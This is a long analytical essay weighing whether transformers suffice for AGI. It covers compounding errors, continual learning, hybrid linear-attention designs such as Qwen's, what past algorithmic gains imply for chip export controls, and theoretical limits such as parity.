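Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training video. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded demonstrations. The table gives average success rates over ten trials per task in each laboratory.

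| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The V-JEPA 2 paper also reports a test of planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes per movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed a pick-and-place task. This supports LeCun's preference for predicting summaries rather than images, though it was apparently the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and more tuning might help.

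The result is promising but modest. The robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, even though the first task includes the second. Either the extra goal pictures helped or 20 trials are too few for fine comparisons. The pick-and-place tasks needed three goal pictures, which the software switched between on a fixed schedule, and the researchers chose the camera position by hand. The robot also didn't learn from its own attempts, because its weights were fixed, as a chatbot's are.

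### The argument from compounding errors

Assran and colleagues also report that V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions get worse the further ahead it looks, because each prediction builds on the last. This is awkward for LeCun, who has long made the same complaint about LLMs. A language model writes one token, adds it to the text, and predicts the next token from the longer text. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes the slide on which he turned this into a formula. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent and the model can't recover from them, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

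P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer has no errors about 37% of the time, and a 500-token answer about 0.7% of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066). Better training only moves the problem to longer answers. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the figure for 500 tokens to 61%, but the figure for 5,000 tokens is still only 0.7%.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the argument's algebra but questions its assumptions, starting with the independence of token errors. Suppose a model gives 500-token answers and misunderstands one question in twenty. It gets 100 tokens wrong in that answer and none in the other nineteen. Its average error rate is 1% per token, yet 95% of its answers are flawless. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence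 a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

The second assumption is that errors are permanent. Suppose instead that a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r at each later step. The probability of being on track then settles at r/(r + e). With r at 10% and e at 1%, that is about 91%, whether the answer has 500 tokens or 5,000. Models do recover in practice. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model can correct a wrong answer in its chain of thought before giving its final answer, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer.

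But recovery depends on recognising the error. Sutskever, in his interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), describes asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when told about that one, it brings back the first. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Compounding error therefore makes long tasks difficult, but the formula doesn't prove that LLMs have a ceiling.

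The argument also has little to do with the transformer. As *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) observes, the argument is against committing to one token at a time. A recurrent network that wrote the same way would have the same problem. V-JEPA 2-AC copes because it gets a new camera image after every movement, and a coding agent that runs its tests after every change gets a similar correction.

### Exact rules

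Conventional software doesn't drift like this, because it applies the same rule exactly every time. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need a similar way to apply rules. In one of his examples, a simple network learns to copy binary numbers, but is trained only on even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, it tends to output 1110. A person would see at once that the task is to copy the input. The network has no variable that stands for "whatever the input is", and nothing in its training required a 1 in the last place.

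Marcus's objection applies to neural networks in general, but probably somewhat less to transformers than to the networks he first criticised, because attention uses the same weights at every position and so a transformer can learn to copy a token from wherever it occurs. He favours "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine networks with explicit rules. One example is DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024), in which a transformer suggests lines and points to add to a diagram and a hand-written logic program deduces what follows. It solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. Language models have since won olympiad gold by writing ordinary prose proofs, so the separate logic program now looks less necessary, at least in mathematics.

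Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, wants to combine more methods. In his Hyperon project, logical reasoning, evolutionary search and neural networks read from and write to a shared store of knowledge. In a 2023 paper he argued that improving LLMs step by step wouldn't reach human-level AGI with any realistic amount of compute, but that LLMs could be an important part of a system that did. No system built this way has come close to the breadth of the leading language models. If one succeeded, it would be a borderline case for the sufficiency claim.

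### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", thinks that human text is the wrong place to start. He told Patel in *Richard Sutton* that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. An agent acts, observes what happens and receives a reward, and its knowledge consists of predictions that it can test against later experience. A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, but after it answers, it receives no feedback on whether the answer was right.

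Patel objected that a model which wins gold at the mathematics olympiad surely has the goal of solving the problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because its rules are known in advance, so a system can work out their consequences without learning anything about the world. His reply is weaker for software and office work, where laboratories now train models on whether the finished work succeeds. Sutton is right that next-token training has no goal in his sense, but this later stage of training does.

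He has a better argument about who decides what the model practises. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, set out their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulation of it. An agent's knowledge will therefore always be approximate, and the agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Human experts would have to work out most of the problem before anyone could make artificial training data for it. When the interviewer mentioned self-driving cars that learned largely in simulation, Javed answered that engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it.

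This is why Sutton calls LLMs both a positive and a negative example of the lesson in his own essay. They can use enormous amounts of computation, but their knowledge comes from people, and the supply of human text is finite.

DeepMind's MuZero learned a model of board games and Atari games and planned with it in 2019, and V-JEPA 2-AC does the same for a robot arm, so Sutton goes too far when he says that nobody in the field has built such a system. Javed's narrower claim, that no system plans with abstractions it discovered itself, is harder to answer. V-JEPA 2-AC plans a quarter of a second ahead, while a person planning a journey thinks in terms of flights and hotels.

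Sutton's ideal agent has four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component, and a model of what each action will cause. A transformer could serve as any of them.

### Why models need so many examples

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which doesn't disclose its methods. He told Patel in November 2025 that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this the most fundamental problem.

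One part of the problem is sample efficiency, the amount of data a learner needs. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 110 million words by the age of fifteen, or roughly 150 million tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla trained on nearly ten thousand times as many tokens. It could reproduce far more facts than a fifteen-year-old, but Sutskever argues that teenagers understand what they know more deeply and don't make the mistakes that models make.

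Driving is the usual example. The writer of the essay in Transformer qualified for a Florida licence after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's cars have covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 6.7 million hours, or over 130,000 times the writer's supervised practice. The comparison is unfair in some ways. The 200 million miles are the distance the cars have driven, not the distance they needed to learn, and people expect a robotaxi to be safer than a teenager. A teenager also starts with sixteen years of seeing and moving, and with whatever abilities evolution supplied.

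Sutskever accepts the point about evolution for vision and movement, but he doesn't think it works for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that if people still learn those from relatively few examples, they probably have a better learning method. He allows one other possibility, that a human neuron does more computation than researchers think.

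Supporters of LLMs can reply that pre-training should count as the model's evolution and childhood together, so the relevant measure is how fast a trained model picks up a new task, and a few examples in its context are often enough. But if a few examples were enough for most tasks, laboratories wouldn't need to build so many practice environments. Sutskever likens today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career. He suspects that companies also choose practice tasks that look like the published tests, which would help explain why high scores haven't had a matching effect on the economy.

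Part of the waste comes from how reinforcement learning works. A model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it finishes a task and receives one score, and training uses that score for every step. A value function would give the model earlier signals, just as a chess player who loses a piece for nothing knows at once that the move was bad. But Sutskever says that anything a value function makes possible could be done without one, only more slowly. If so, more chips can make up for some of the poor sample efficiency.

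François Chollet, a former Google researcher, defines intelligence as "the efficiency of acquiring new skills", according to Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI*. By that standard, a model that knows almost everything but learns slowly isn't very intelligent. He designed the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test this. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Mike Knoop, who founded the ARC Prize with Chollet, said that the transformer can represent very long chains of exact deduction but lacks "the proper learning algorithm". The two have since started a company, Ndea, that searches for short programs which reproduce the examples, using a neural network to suggest which programs to try. Leading models now solve nearly all of the 2019 puzzles, which weakens the claim that LLMs can't work out an unfamiliar rule from a few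 examples. Their scores don't show how much practice on similar puzzles they needed first.

Sutskever says the experiments behind the transformer used no more than 64 graphics chips from 2017, and he thinks SSI's $3 billion is enough to prove a new idea. He adds that building the very best system takes much more compute, especially when everyone uses the same methods. If he is right, a country short of chips might still discover the missing principle but would have more difficulty exploiting it.

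### What happens when a model keeps learning

Models also stop learning when people start using them. Jerry Tworek worked on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and left the company in 2026. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he says that a model that fails has no good way to update its knowledge. He wouldn't call a system AGI unless it could get itself unstuck. In another interview reported by The Decoder, he said AGI could still arrive by 2029, so someone can believe that current models lack something AGI needs and still expect it soon.

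His company, Core Automation, is working on new learning algorithms and on designs meant to scale better than transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. That makes it the clearest challenge to the transformer itself among these alternatives. Axios (2026) reported in August that the company wanted to raise up to $500 million.

Developers keep a transformer's weights fixed because simply training on each new experience damages what the model already knows, not because the design requires it. Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen even in a tiny network. Suppose a network multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. Both weights are 1, so the input (1, 1) gives 2, which is correct. Now the network has to learn that (1, 0) should give 3. The second input is zero, so training can change only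 the first weight, which rises to 3. The network now gets (1, 0) right, but its answer for (1, 1) has become 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both right, but training on the new example alone can't find them.

The standard remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones, or at least to learn from a large and varied batch. Javed says that Cursor, which makes programming software, does something like this with its autocomplete model by collecting data from many users before making one update. But every user gets the same update, and someone who wants to teach a personal copy something specific has data from only one user to train it on.

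Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable", and he proposes two changes. The first is to give each weight its own learned step size, so that most weights would hardly move when a new example arrives. In the tiny network, that would protect the old answer but also block the new one. The second change, continually adding units with random weights, can solve this problem. Suppose one of these units computes the first input minus the second. It gives 0 for (1, 1) and 1 for (1, 0), so giving its output a weight of 2 corrects the new answer and leaves the old one unchanged.

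Sutton's group published continual backprop, the algorithm behind the second change, in *Nature* in 2024. Their main result was on a different problem, the gradual loss of the ability to learn anything new. They trained an ordinary network to tell apart one pair of image categories after another. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, and continual backprop prevented this decline. The networks were tiny compared with an LLM. Javed doubts that anyone could add the full method to an existing model, and thinks developers would have to train a new one from scratch. Sutton hopes to have it working within a couple of years.

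Other researchers have made progress on continual learning with transformers. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) gave a transformer a large table of memory slots and updated only the slots that a new text used unusually heavily. Ordinary training on new facts cut the model's score on an older set of questions by 89%, while this method cut it by 11% and taught the new facts equally well. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, answered without the text, rose from 33.5% to 47%, but it still tended to forget earlier passages as it studied more. These experiments suggest that continual learning may need a new training method and perhaps one new kind of layer. However, they tested the recall of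 facts, which is much less than a person learns from a year in a job.

### Whether notes can take the place of learning

The existing workaround is to keep recent events in the model's context and save notes for later. Patel argued to Sutton that models adapt within their context, for example when they abandon a failing approach halfway through a problem. Sutton answered that a system that learned continually would put that information into its weights.

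Notes may be better for facts and instructions. A client's preferences or a company's rules fit into a short file that people can read, correct and copy to another model. Javed accepts that some of what an assistant learns about its user can stay in the context.

The volume of text is a harder problem. Someone who read for a working year of 2,000 hours would get through about forty times as much text as a million-token context holds. Ordinary attention over all of it would need about 1,600 times as much computation as attention over a million tokens. Notes avoid that computation only by leaving out most of what was read.

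Skills are even harder to learn from written notes. Javed describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can't walk until they relearn it, over two or three years, by watching their feet. A note telling them to watch their feet would have been accurate on the first day, but it wouldn't have let them walk. Some office skills may be similar, such as knowing which of a hundred small problems in a project will matter. How much of these skills a model can get from written notes is probably the most important open question about the sufficiency claim.

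No person starts out knowing every job, so Sutskever thinks people should expect AGI to be something like a brilliant fifteen-year-old who goes out and learns to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel added that thousands of copies could learn different jobs at once and then combine what they had learned. Nobody has shown that this works, and Sutton warns that knowledge from other copies could corrupt a mind. If it did work, a system would improve faster with more copies in use, and running them would take many chips.

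## The case that the transformer will be replaced by degrees

Some people expect better designs than the transformer but don't think AGI has to wait for one. They expect new components to replace parts of the transformer one at a time, and think AGI could arrive at any point along the way. Sam Altman seems to think something like this. In February 2026 he told students at a Stanford hackathon that he would bet there was "another new architecture to find", one that would be as big a gain over transformers as transformers were over LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the recurrent design they replaced.

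Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* treats the remark as a retreat from Altman's earlier confidence that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that Altman also told sophomores in the audience that they would "graduate into a world with AGI in it", which would normally be in 2028. The transformer took five years to get from publication to ChatGPT, so Altman probably didn't mean that AGI depended on a design nobody had found yet, unless he expected AI to find it and scale it up very quickly.

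Altman hasn't lost faith in scaling either. In a later talk at Stanford, covered in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he called betting against the scaling of LLMs "quite misguided", though he admitted that they seem much worse than people at very long tasks that need good judgement.

In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach suggests that the transformer might become "one component in a larger stack", with attention for recalling details, layers that need less computation for processing long sequences, and perhaps other methods for producing several words at once. This is plausible partly because each kind of layer is good at something different. Companies have also put years of work into software and chips that run attention well, and they would lose much less of that work by replacing some of the layers than by starting again.

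### Why long texts are expensive

Most of the replacement so far has been meant to reduce computation and memory use. In a model with full attention, computation grows with the square of the text's length, and the model has to keep a key and a value for every token it has read. Dubach puts the memory needed for these keys and values at roughly 320 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model with a million tokens of context.

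Linear attention avoids both costs by leaving out the softmax. Without it, the output for a query q is the sum of (q · kᵢ)vᵢ over all earlier tokens, where kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i. The same sum can be written as

Sᵀq, where S = k₁v₁ᵀ + k₂v₂ᵀ + …

S is a fixed-size matrix that the model updates once per token. To answer a query, the model multiplies the query by S without going back to the individual tokens. Softmax attention can't be computed this way because each weight depends on all the scores.

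State-space layers have a similar design but come from control theory, where engineers describe a moving system with a small set of numbers and a rule for updating them. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) explains that Mamba, the best-known of these designs, makes the update depend on the current token, so the layer can keep some inputs and discard others. An LSTM also keeps a state of fixed size, but the newer layers can process many tokens in parallel during training, which lets them compete with the transformer on modern chips.

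The table compares one attention head with one linear-attention head, both using vectors of 128 numbers. Attention needs 128 multiplications to score each earlier token and another 128 to mix in its value. The linear head uses a common form of the update, which takes about 4 × 128² multiplications per token.

| | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: multiplications | 12.8 billion | 128 trillion | 10,000 times |
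| Linear attention: multiplications | 0.66 billion | 66 billion | 100 times |
| Attention: numbers stored | 2.56 million | 256 million | 100 times |
| Linear attention: numbers stored | 16,384 | 16,384 | None |

Linear attention does about a twentieth of the arithmetic of standard attention at 10,000 tokens and about a two-thousandth at a million. The saving for a whole model is smaller, because the feed-forward networks do the same work per token in either design. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) notes that attention's share of the computation depends heavily on the number of layers and on the feed-forward networks, though attention can dominate the computation needed to run a model at 128,000 tokens.

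### What a fixed-size memory loses

The simple version of linear attention adds every new entry to what S already holds. Suppose a document gives a price as 10 and later corrects it to 12, and both mentions have the same key. A query for the price would return 22.

Gated DeltaNet, the linear layer in several current models, fixes this in four steps:

1. It shrinks the whole of S by a factor between 0 and 1, so old entries fade.
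2. It looks up what S already holds for the new key.
3. It subtracts that from the new value to get an error.
4. It writes some fraction of the error back to S.

With no fading and the full error written, the layer looks up 10, finds an error of 2 and stores 12.

But S still has limited capacity. Entries don't interfere when their keys are at right angles, and 128 dimensions allow at most 128 such keys. A million-token text contains far more facts than that, so some will blur together. More layers of the same kind don't help much. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that, on the tasks it analyses, even exponentially more linear layers make up for only a little missing full attention. Designers therefore tend to keep some full attention for looking up exact details.

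The update is also a simple form of learning, because it corrects a prediction by its error, and the layer does this while the model is in use. However, each head's memory is tiny and starts empty with every new text unless the software saves it. Hybrids therefore reduce the computing that long contexts need but do little about the lack of continual learning.

### Qwen's hybrid models

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 is a current example. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes its layout as three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one layer of full attention, repeated through the network. According to *TinyCeNN-LM* (2026), six of the 24 layers in the 0.8-billion-parameter version use full attention.

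With so few of these layers, any waste in them matters more. Softmax weights have to add up to one even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant, and models often put the spare weight on the first token. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the first token received 46.7% of the attention in an ordinary model but only 4.8% after the designers added a gate that can reduce a head's output. Qwen3.5 has this gate.

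The mixture varies by developer. Kimi Linear also has three linear layers for each layer of full attention, while MiniMax-01 has seven. OLMo3 has no linear layers, but three-quarters of its layers apply ordinary attention to only the most recent 4,096 tokens.

The best controlled evidence comes from the Qwen team's report, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). The team trained three models with 28 layers and 25 billion parameters each. All three were mixtures of experts, which split the feed-forward part into many small networks and use only a few for each token, so about 3 billion parameters were active at a time. Each model trained on 400 billion tokens in short passages and then on 80 billion in longer ones. One model used full attention in every layer. The other two used it in one layer out of four. In the remaining layers, one of them used Gated DeltaNet and the other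 used attention over the last 128 tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Short-window hybrid | Gated DeltaNet hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.65 | 66.30 | 66.26 |
| Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 37.59 | 40.67 | 42.82 |
| Specialist knowledge (SuperGPQA) | 21.76 | 22.45 | 23.45 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 49.40 | 45.48 | 53.98 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.13 | 74.22 | 77.07 |
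| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 63.78 | 65.88 | 68.72 |
| Knowledge in many languages (MMMLU) | 47.74 | 51.33 | 54.83 |
| Python programming (EvalPlus) | 51.01 | 52.12 | 49.71 |
| Programming in other languages (MultiPL-E) | 39.73 | 41.93 | 47.48 |
| Average | 49.87 | 51.15 | 53.81 |

The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat full attention on eight of nine tests, so the more efficient design apparently also performed better. But the company was testing its own product, with one model of each kind, and the team says it can't tell which part of the design caused the improvement.

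The saving on long texts follows from the arithmetic, but the gain in quality may not hold at every scale. In a smaller experiment, *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026) compared Gated DeltaNet with ordinary attention at four network widths, using perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Gated DeltaNet's perplexity was lower by 2.79 points at a width of 128, 2.55 at 256 and 1.12 at 512, but higher by 0.10 at 1,024. These models were tiny, and the Qwen result suggests that a mixture of both kinds of layer can still perform better at a much larger size.

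This kind of hybrid can reduce the total computation for attention by at most a factor of four, because one layer in four still uses full attention, and the computation still grows with the square of the text's length. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model that the report introduces, therefore changes the remaining layers too. A small extra network scores the earlier text in blocks of four tokens and selects up to 512 blocks, so full attention covers only about 2,000 tokens. With a million tokens of context, the attention module runs 7.6 times faster when processing input and 4.9 times faster when generating output. Accuracy held up, and it rose on the longest texts. On a test that hides eight similar items in a text of a million tokens, the score rose from 20.7 to 26.4, which is still poor.

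Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a borderline case for the sufficiency claim. It keeps the stack of layers, the feed-forward networks and next-token training, and a quarter of its layers still use a form of attention. If a descendant of it reached AGI, supporters of the claim could reasonably call that system a transformer.

### Three possible effects on the demand for chips

For export controls, whether a successor is still called a transformer matters less than how it changes the demand for chips. Suppose one country has a million advanced chips and its rival has 100,000, and a dangerous capability takes 400,000 chips to build with today's methods.

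- **The successor uses more compute well.** Its advantage grows with the amount of compute. If it makes the larger stock of chips 30 times as effective and the smaller stock only 10 times as effective, a tenfold lead becomes a thirtyfold one. Chips become more valuable than before.
- **The successor needs somewhat less compute.** Everyone's chips become, say, five times as effective. The lead is still tenfold, but the dangerous capability now takes 80,000 chips, so the rival can build it. Demand probably doesn't fall, because developers can spend the saving on larger models, longer contexts or more users.
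- **The successor needs so little compute that chips stop being scarce.** If it cuts the requirement by a factor of 10,000, the capability takes 40 chips, and no plausible export control could prevent a rival from getting them.

Even with a saving that large, more chips would still let a country run more copies. A country that could run a million automated researchers would have a great advantage over one that could run 100,000. Controls could still limit how much a rival did with the capability, even though they would no longer keep the rival from having it.

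Linear attention lets a given chip handle more text, which at first modestly reduces the number of chips needed. If it later makes it practical for agents to work for weeks on one project, total demand for chips could rise. How long export controls would need to hold depends heavily on which effect is larger, and the best evidence on that comes from earlier changes of design.

### Whether past gains grew with scale

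Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, set out to explain an estimate that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They measured each improvement by the compute it saves, so a method that gets the same result with a tenth of the compute has a gain of 10.

They began by removing improvements from a small transformer, such as newer activation functions and better methods of adjusting the weights. Most changes were worth less than a factor of two. At this scale, all the tested changes together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, gave a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, and both figures are far below 22,000.

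They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer improved faster with added compute, so its advantage kept growing with scale. By contrast, a 2017-style transformer and a modern one improved at almost the same rate.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the amount of compute that leading developers used in 2023. They estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early transformers, a 3.7-fold gain from the better balance of model size and data that DeepMind introduced with Chinchilla, and most of the rest from mixtures of experts and smaller changes. The total gain is about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of it.

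*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the original estimate, credited the transformer with much less than this. It fitted a statistical model to results from 230 published systems and attributed about 20% of the gains, or nearly two years of progress, to the architecture. But it also warned that this could be too low if the transformer made it easier to use more compute, and the later experiments suggest that it did.

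The extrapolation is very long. Gundlach and colleagues trained no transformer with more than 29 million parameters, so a small error in either slope would considerably change the result at 2023 scale. They also acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers, while almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. I trust the direction of the result more than the figure of 352.

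A successor that resembles the transformer in this respect will make large stocks of chips more valuable. It may also be hard to find without them, because a design that wins only at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use. But Byrnes and Huang expect a shortage of chips to push researchers towards better algorithms. Both could be right about different kinds of improvement, since a shortage encourages researchers to look for savings that show up in small experiments.

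Automated research may have the same bias. Dubach describes AutoResearch, a short program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that has an agent edit training code, run a five-minute experiment and keep the changes that help. It found about 20 improvements that carried over to larger models and together cut the time to reach GPT-2's performance by 11%. Five-minute experiments are good for finding changes like these, but they could easily miss a new architecture as important as the transformer.

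### The disputed yearly rate

The estimates also imply different rates of progress. The last column of the table shows how long a developer with a tenth of a competitor's compute would take to catch up at each rate, if the competitor made no progress.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Years to make up a tenfold shortage |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.83 times | 2.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all improvements | 2.1 times | 3.1 |
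| Gundlach and colleagues, recent models against LSTMs | 1.63 times | 4.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, recent models against ordinary transformers | None | Never |

The last two rows describe the same imaginary series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before. Compared with an LSTM, they seem to get 63% more efficient every year, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. They are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so that comparison shows no yearly progress.

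A country with a fixed stock of chips therefore can't count on any of these rates. Much of the measured progress went to developers who were also buying more compute. But the study stops in 2023, leaves out reinforcement learning, and didn't test better training data, which may matter a lot.

More recent models show that large savings are still possible. The Qwen team reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next beats its much larger predecessor on eight of fourteen tests and trails by at most 2.6 points on the others. It took about a ninth of the training compute, with roughly a third as many active parameters and a third as many training tokens. The predecessor, from the Qwen3.5 generation, was already a hybrid, so the switch to linear layers can't explain the saving. The team changed several other parts of the network and the training method at the same time. A ninefold saving is big enough to bring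 a capability within a rival's reach, but far too small to make chips plentiful.

### The claim of an elevenfold saving

In August 2026, Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reported that a "post-transformer" model cost up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. The claim comes from *BDH-CQ* (2026), by Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Pathway.

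BDH-CQ has only 150 million parameters. It reads the example grids of an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle one after another and updates a memory, much as a linear-attention layer does. It then works on the new grid by repeatedly transforming a set of internal numbers, without writing out a chain of thought. It solved 29.5% of the 400 public puzzles within two attempts, for about $0.0007 each.

The comparison is with GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting, which scored 34.2% at $0.04 per puzzle. BDH-CQ was about 57 times cheaper until OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, which reduced the figure to 11. A price cut can change the ratio this much because Pathway's cost is an estimate of the rent for a graphics chip during the 0.85 seconds a puzzle takes, while OpenAI's is what customers pay.

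BDH-CQ was also trained specifically on puzzles of this type, whereas Luna is a general model that can write software and answer questions. The leading models solve nearly all of these puzzles. When Engdahl and colleagues tested BDH-CQ on sorting bars by height, it was almost perfect with up to five bars, but got only 8 of 24 right with seven bars and 1 of 24 with eight. Including an example with eight bars raised the eight-bar score to 13 of 24. An audit reproduced the main score, and Engdahl and colleagues describe it as independent, although the auditors are co-authors of the paper.

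The result shows that a small model can do some abstract reasoning without putting it into words, and with very little compute. It is still unknown whether general reasoning could take so little, because nobody has yet scaled the design up or trained it on a wide range of tasks.

### How fast a new design would spread

Google published the transformer, and anyone could build one. Hybrid designs have spread in the same way, and chip controls do nothing to stop this exchange of research. A 2024 paper introduced Gated DeltaNet, and by the end of 2025 both Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear used it or a refinement of it. The Qwen report also draws on published work about sparse attention, wider connections between layers and a new optimiser, some of it from competitors.

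Developers may not have to train a new model from scratch. The Qwen team trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with ordinary full attention in a quarter of its layers and switched those layers to the sparse version near the end of training, using about 200 billion tokens to adapt the network. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) studies how to convert existing models into hybrids. One difficulty is choosing which layers should keep full attention, because a 24-layer model that keeps it in six layers has 134,596 possible combinations.

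Reading a paper isn't always enough to copy the design it describes. The Qwen team had to write special software to run Gated DeltaNet two to three times faster on Nvidia's chips. As Dubach says, whatever replaces the transformer also has to suit the available hardware. The team also found that removing information about word order from the full-attention layers made little difference in pre-training, but made the finished model much more likely to write without stopping. A developer who copied a design based on its early test results could miss a problem like this.

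The next large advance might not be published. Engdahl and colleagues keep BDH-CQ's exact update rules and much of its training method secret, and the biggest American laboratories reveal little about their networks. Secrecy would slow a rival, though probably not for long if the gain were obvious. Employees change jobs, and once other researchers know that a better design exists, they know the search is worth the money.

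Keeping the design secret matters more if it needs little compute. A rival who learns of a design that is useful only at enormous scale still has to get the chips, but if the design runs on a few dozen chips, secrecy is the only thing keeping the rival from using it.

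## What the mathematical limits on transformers prove

Some mathematicians and computer scientists have proved theorems about what a transformer can't compute with any setting of its weights. These theorems concern the architecture itself, while most arguments about transformers concern particular models and how laboratories trained them. The theorems could therefore in principle refute the claim that the transformer is sufficient for artificial general intelligence.

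Much of this work uses the same puzzle. Five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps them two at a time, n times. The model reads the list of swaps and has to give the final order. If the first swap is of places 1 and 2 and the second is of places 2 and 3, the order goes from ABCDE to BACDE to BCADE. The same swaps in the opposite order would give CABDE, so the model can't find the answer just by counting how often each swap occurs.

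A person would keep the current order in mind and update it after every swap, which takes n steps for n swaps. Many helpers working at once could be quicker. Any two rearrangements of the five places in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so the helpers can combine neighbouring pairs of swaps, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and twenty for a million. The number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, though slowly, while a transformer has the same number of layers for every input.

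### Parity and confidence

If there are only two cups, and each step either swaps them or leaves them alone, the final order depends on whether the number of swaps is even or odd. Computer scientists call this problem parity. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved two results about it for transformers with a fixed number of layers and heads.

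The stronger result is for "hard" attention, in which each head draws on only the highest-scoring position instead of a weighted mix. Hahn showed that fixing a small share of the steps in the right way can draw every head's attention to them, so that the output depends on only a limited number of the other steps, however long the list is. But parity depends on every step, so the model must get some long lists wrong.

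Real models use soft attention, which takes a weighted mix of its inputs. If the functions in such a network are smooth, changing one of n steps moves the final vector by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, even though the change reverses the correct answer. As lists get longer, the vectors for "even" and "odd" therefore move closer together, and the model's predictions approach random guessing.

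This second result limits confidence, and a model with low confidence can still be right. A model that always gives the correct answer a probability of 50.1% never makes a mistake if the software picks the more likely answer. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a transformer that recognises parity perfectly. They also used layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector, to magnify the small difference until the model's confidence was close to 100%. Hahn had already noted that an equally strong limit on the accuracy of soft attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute.

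### What one pass can compute

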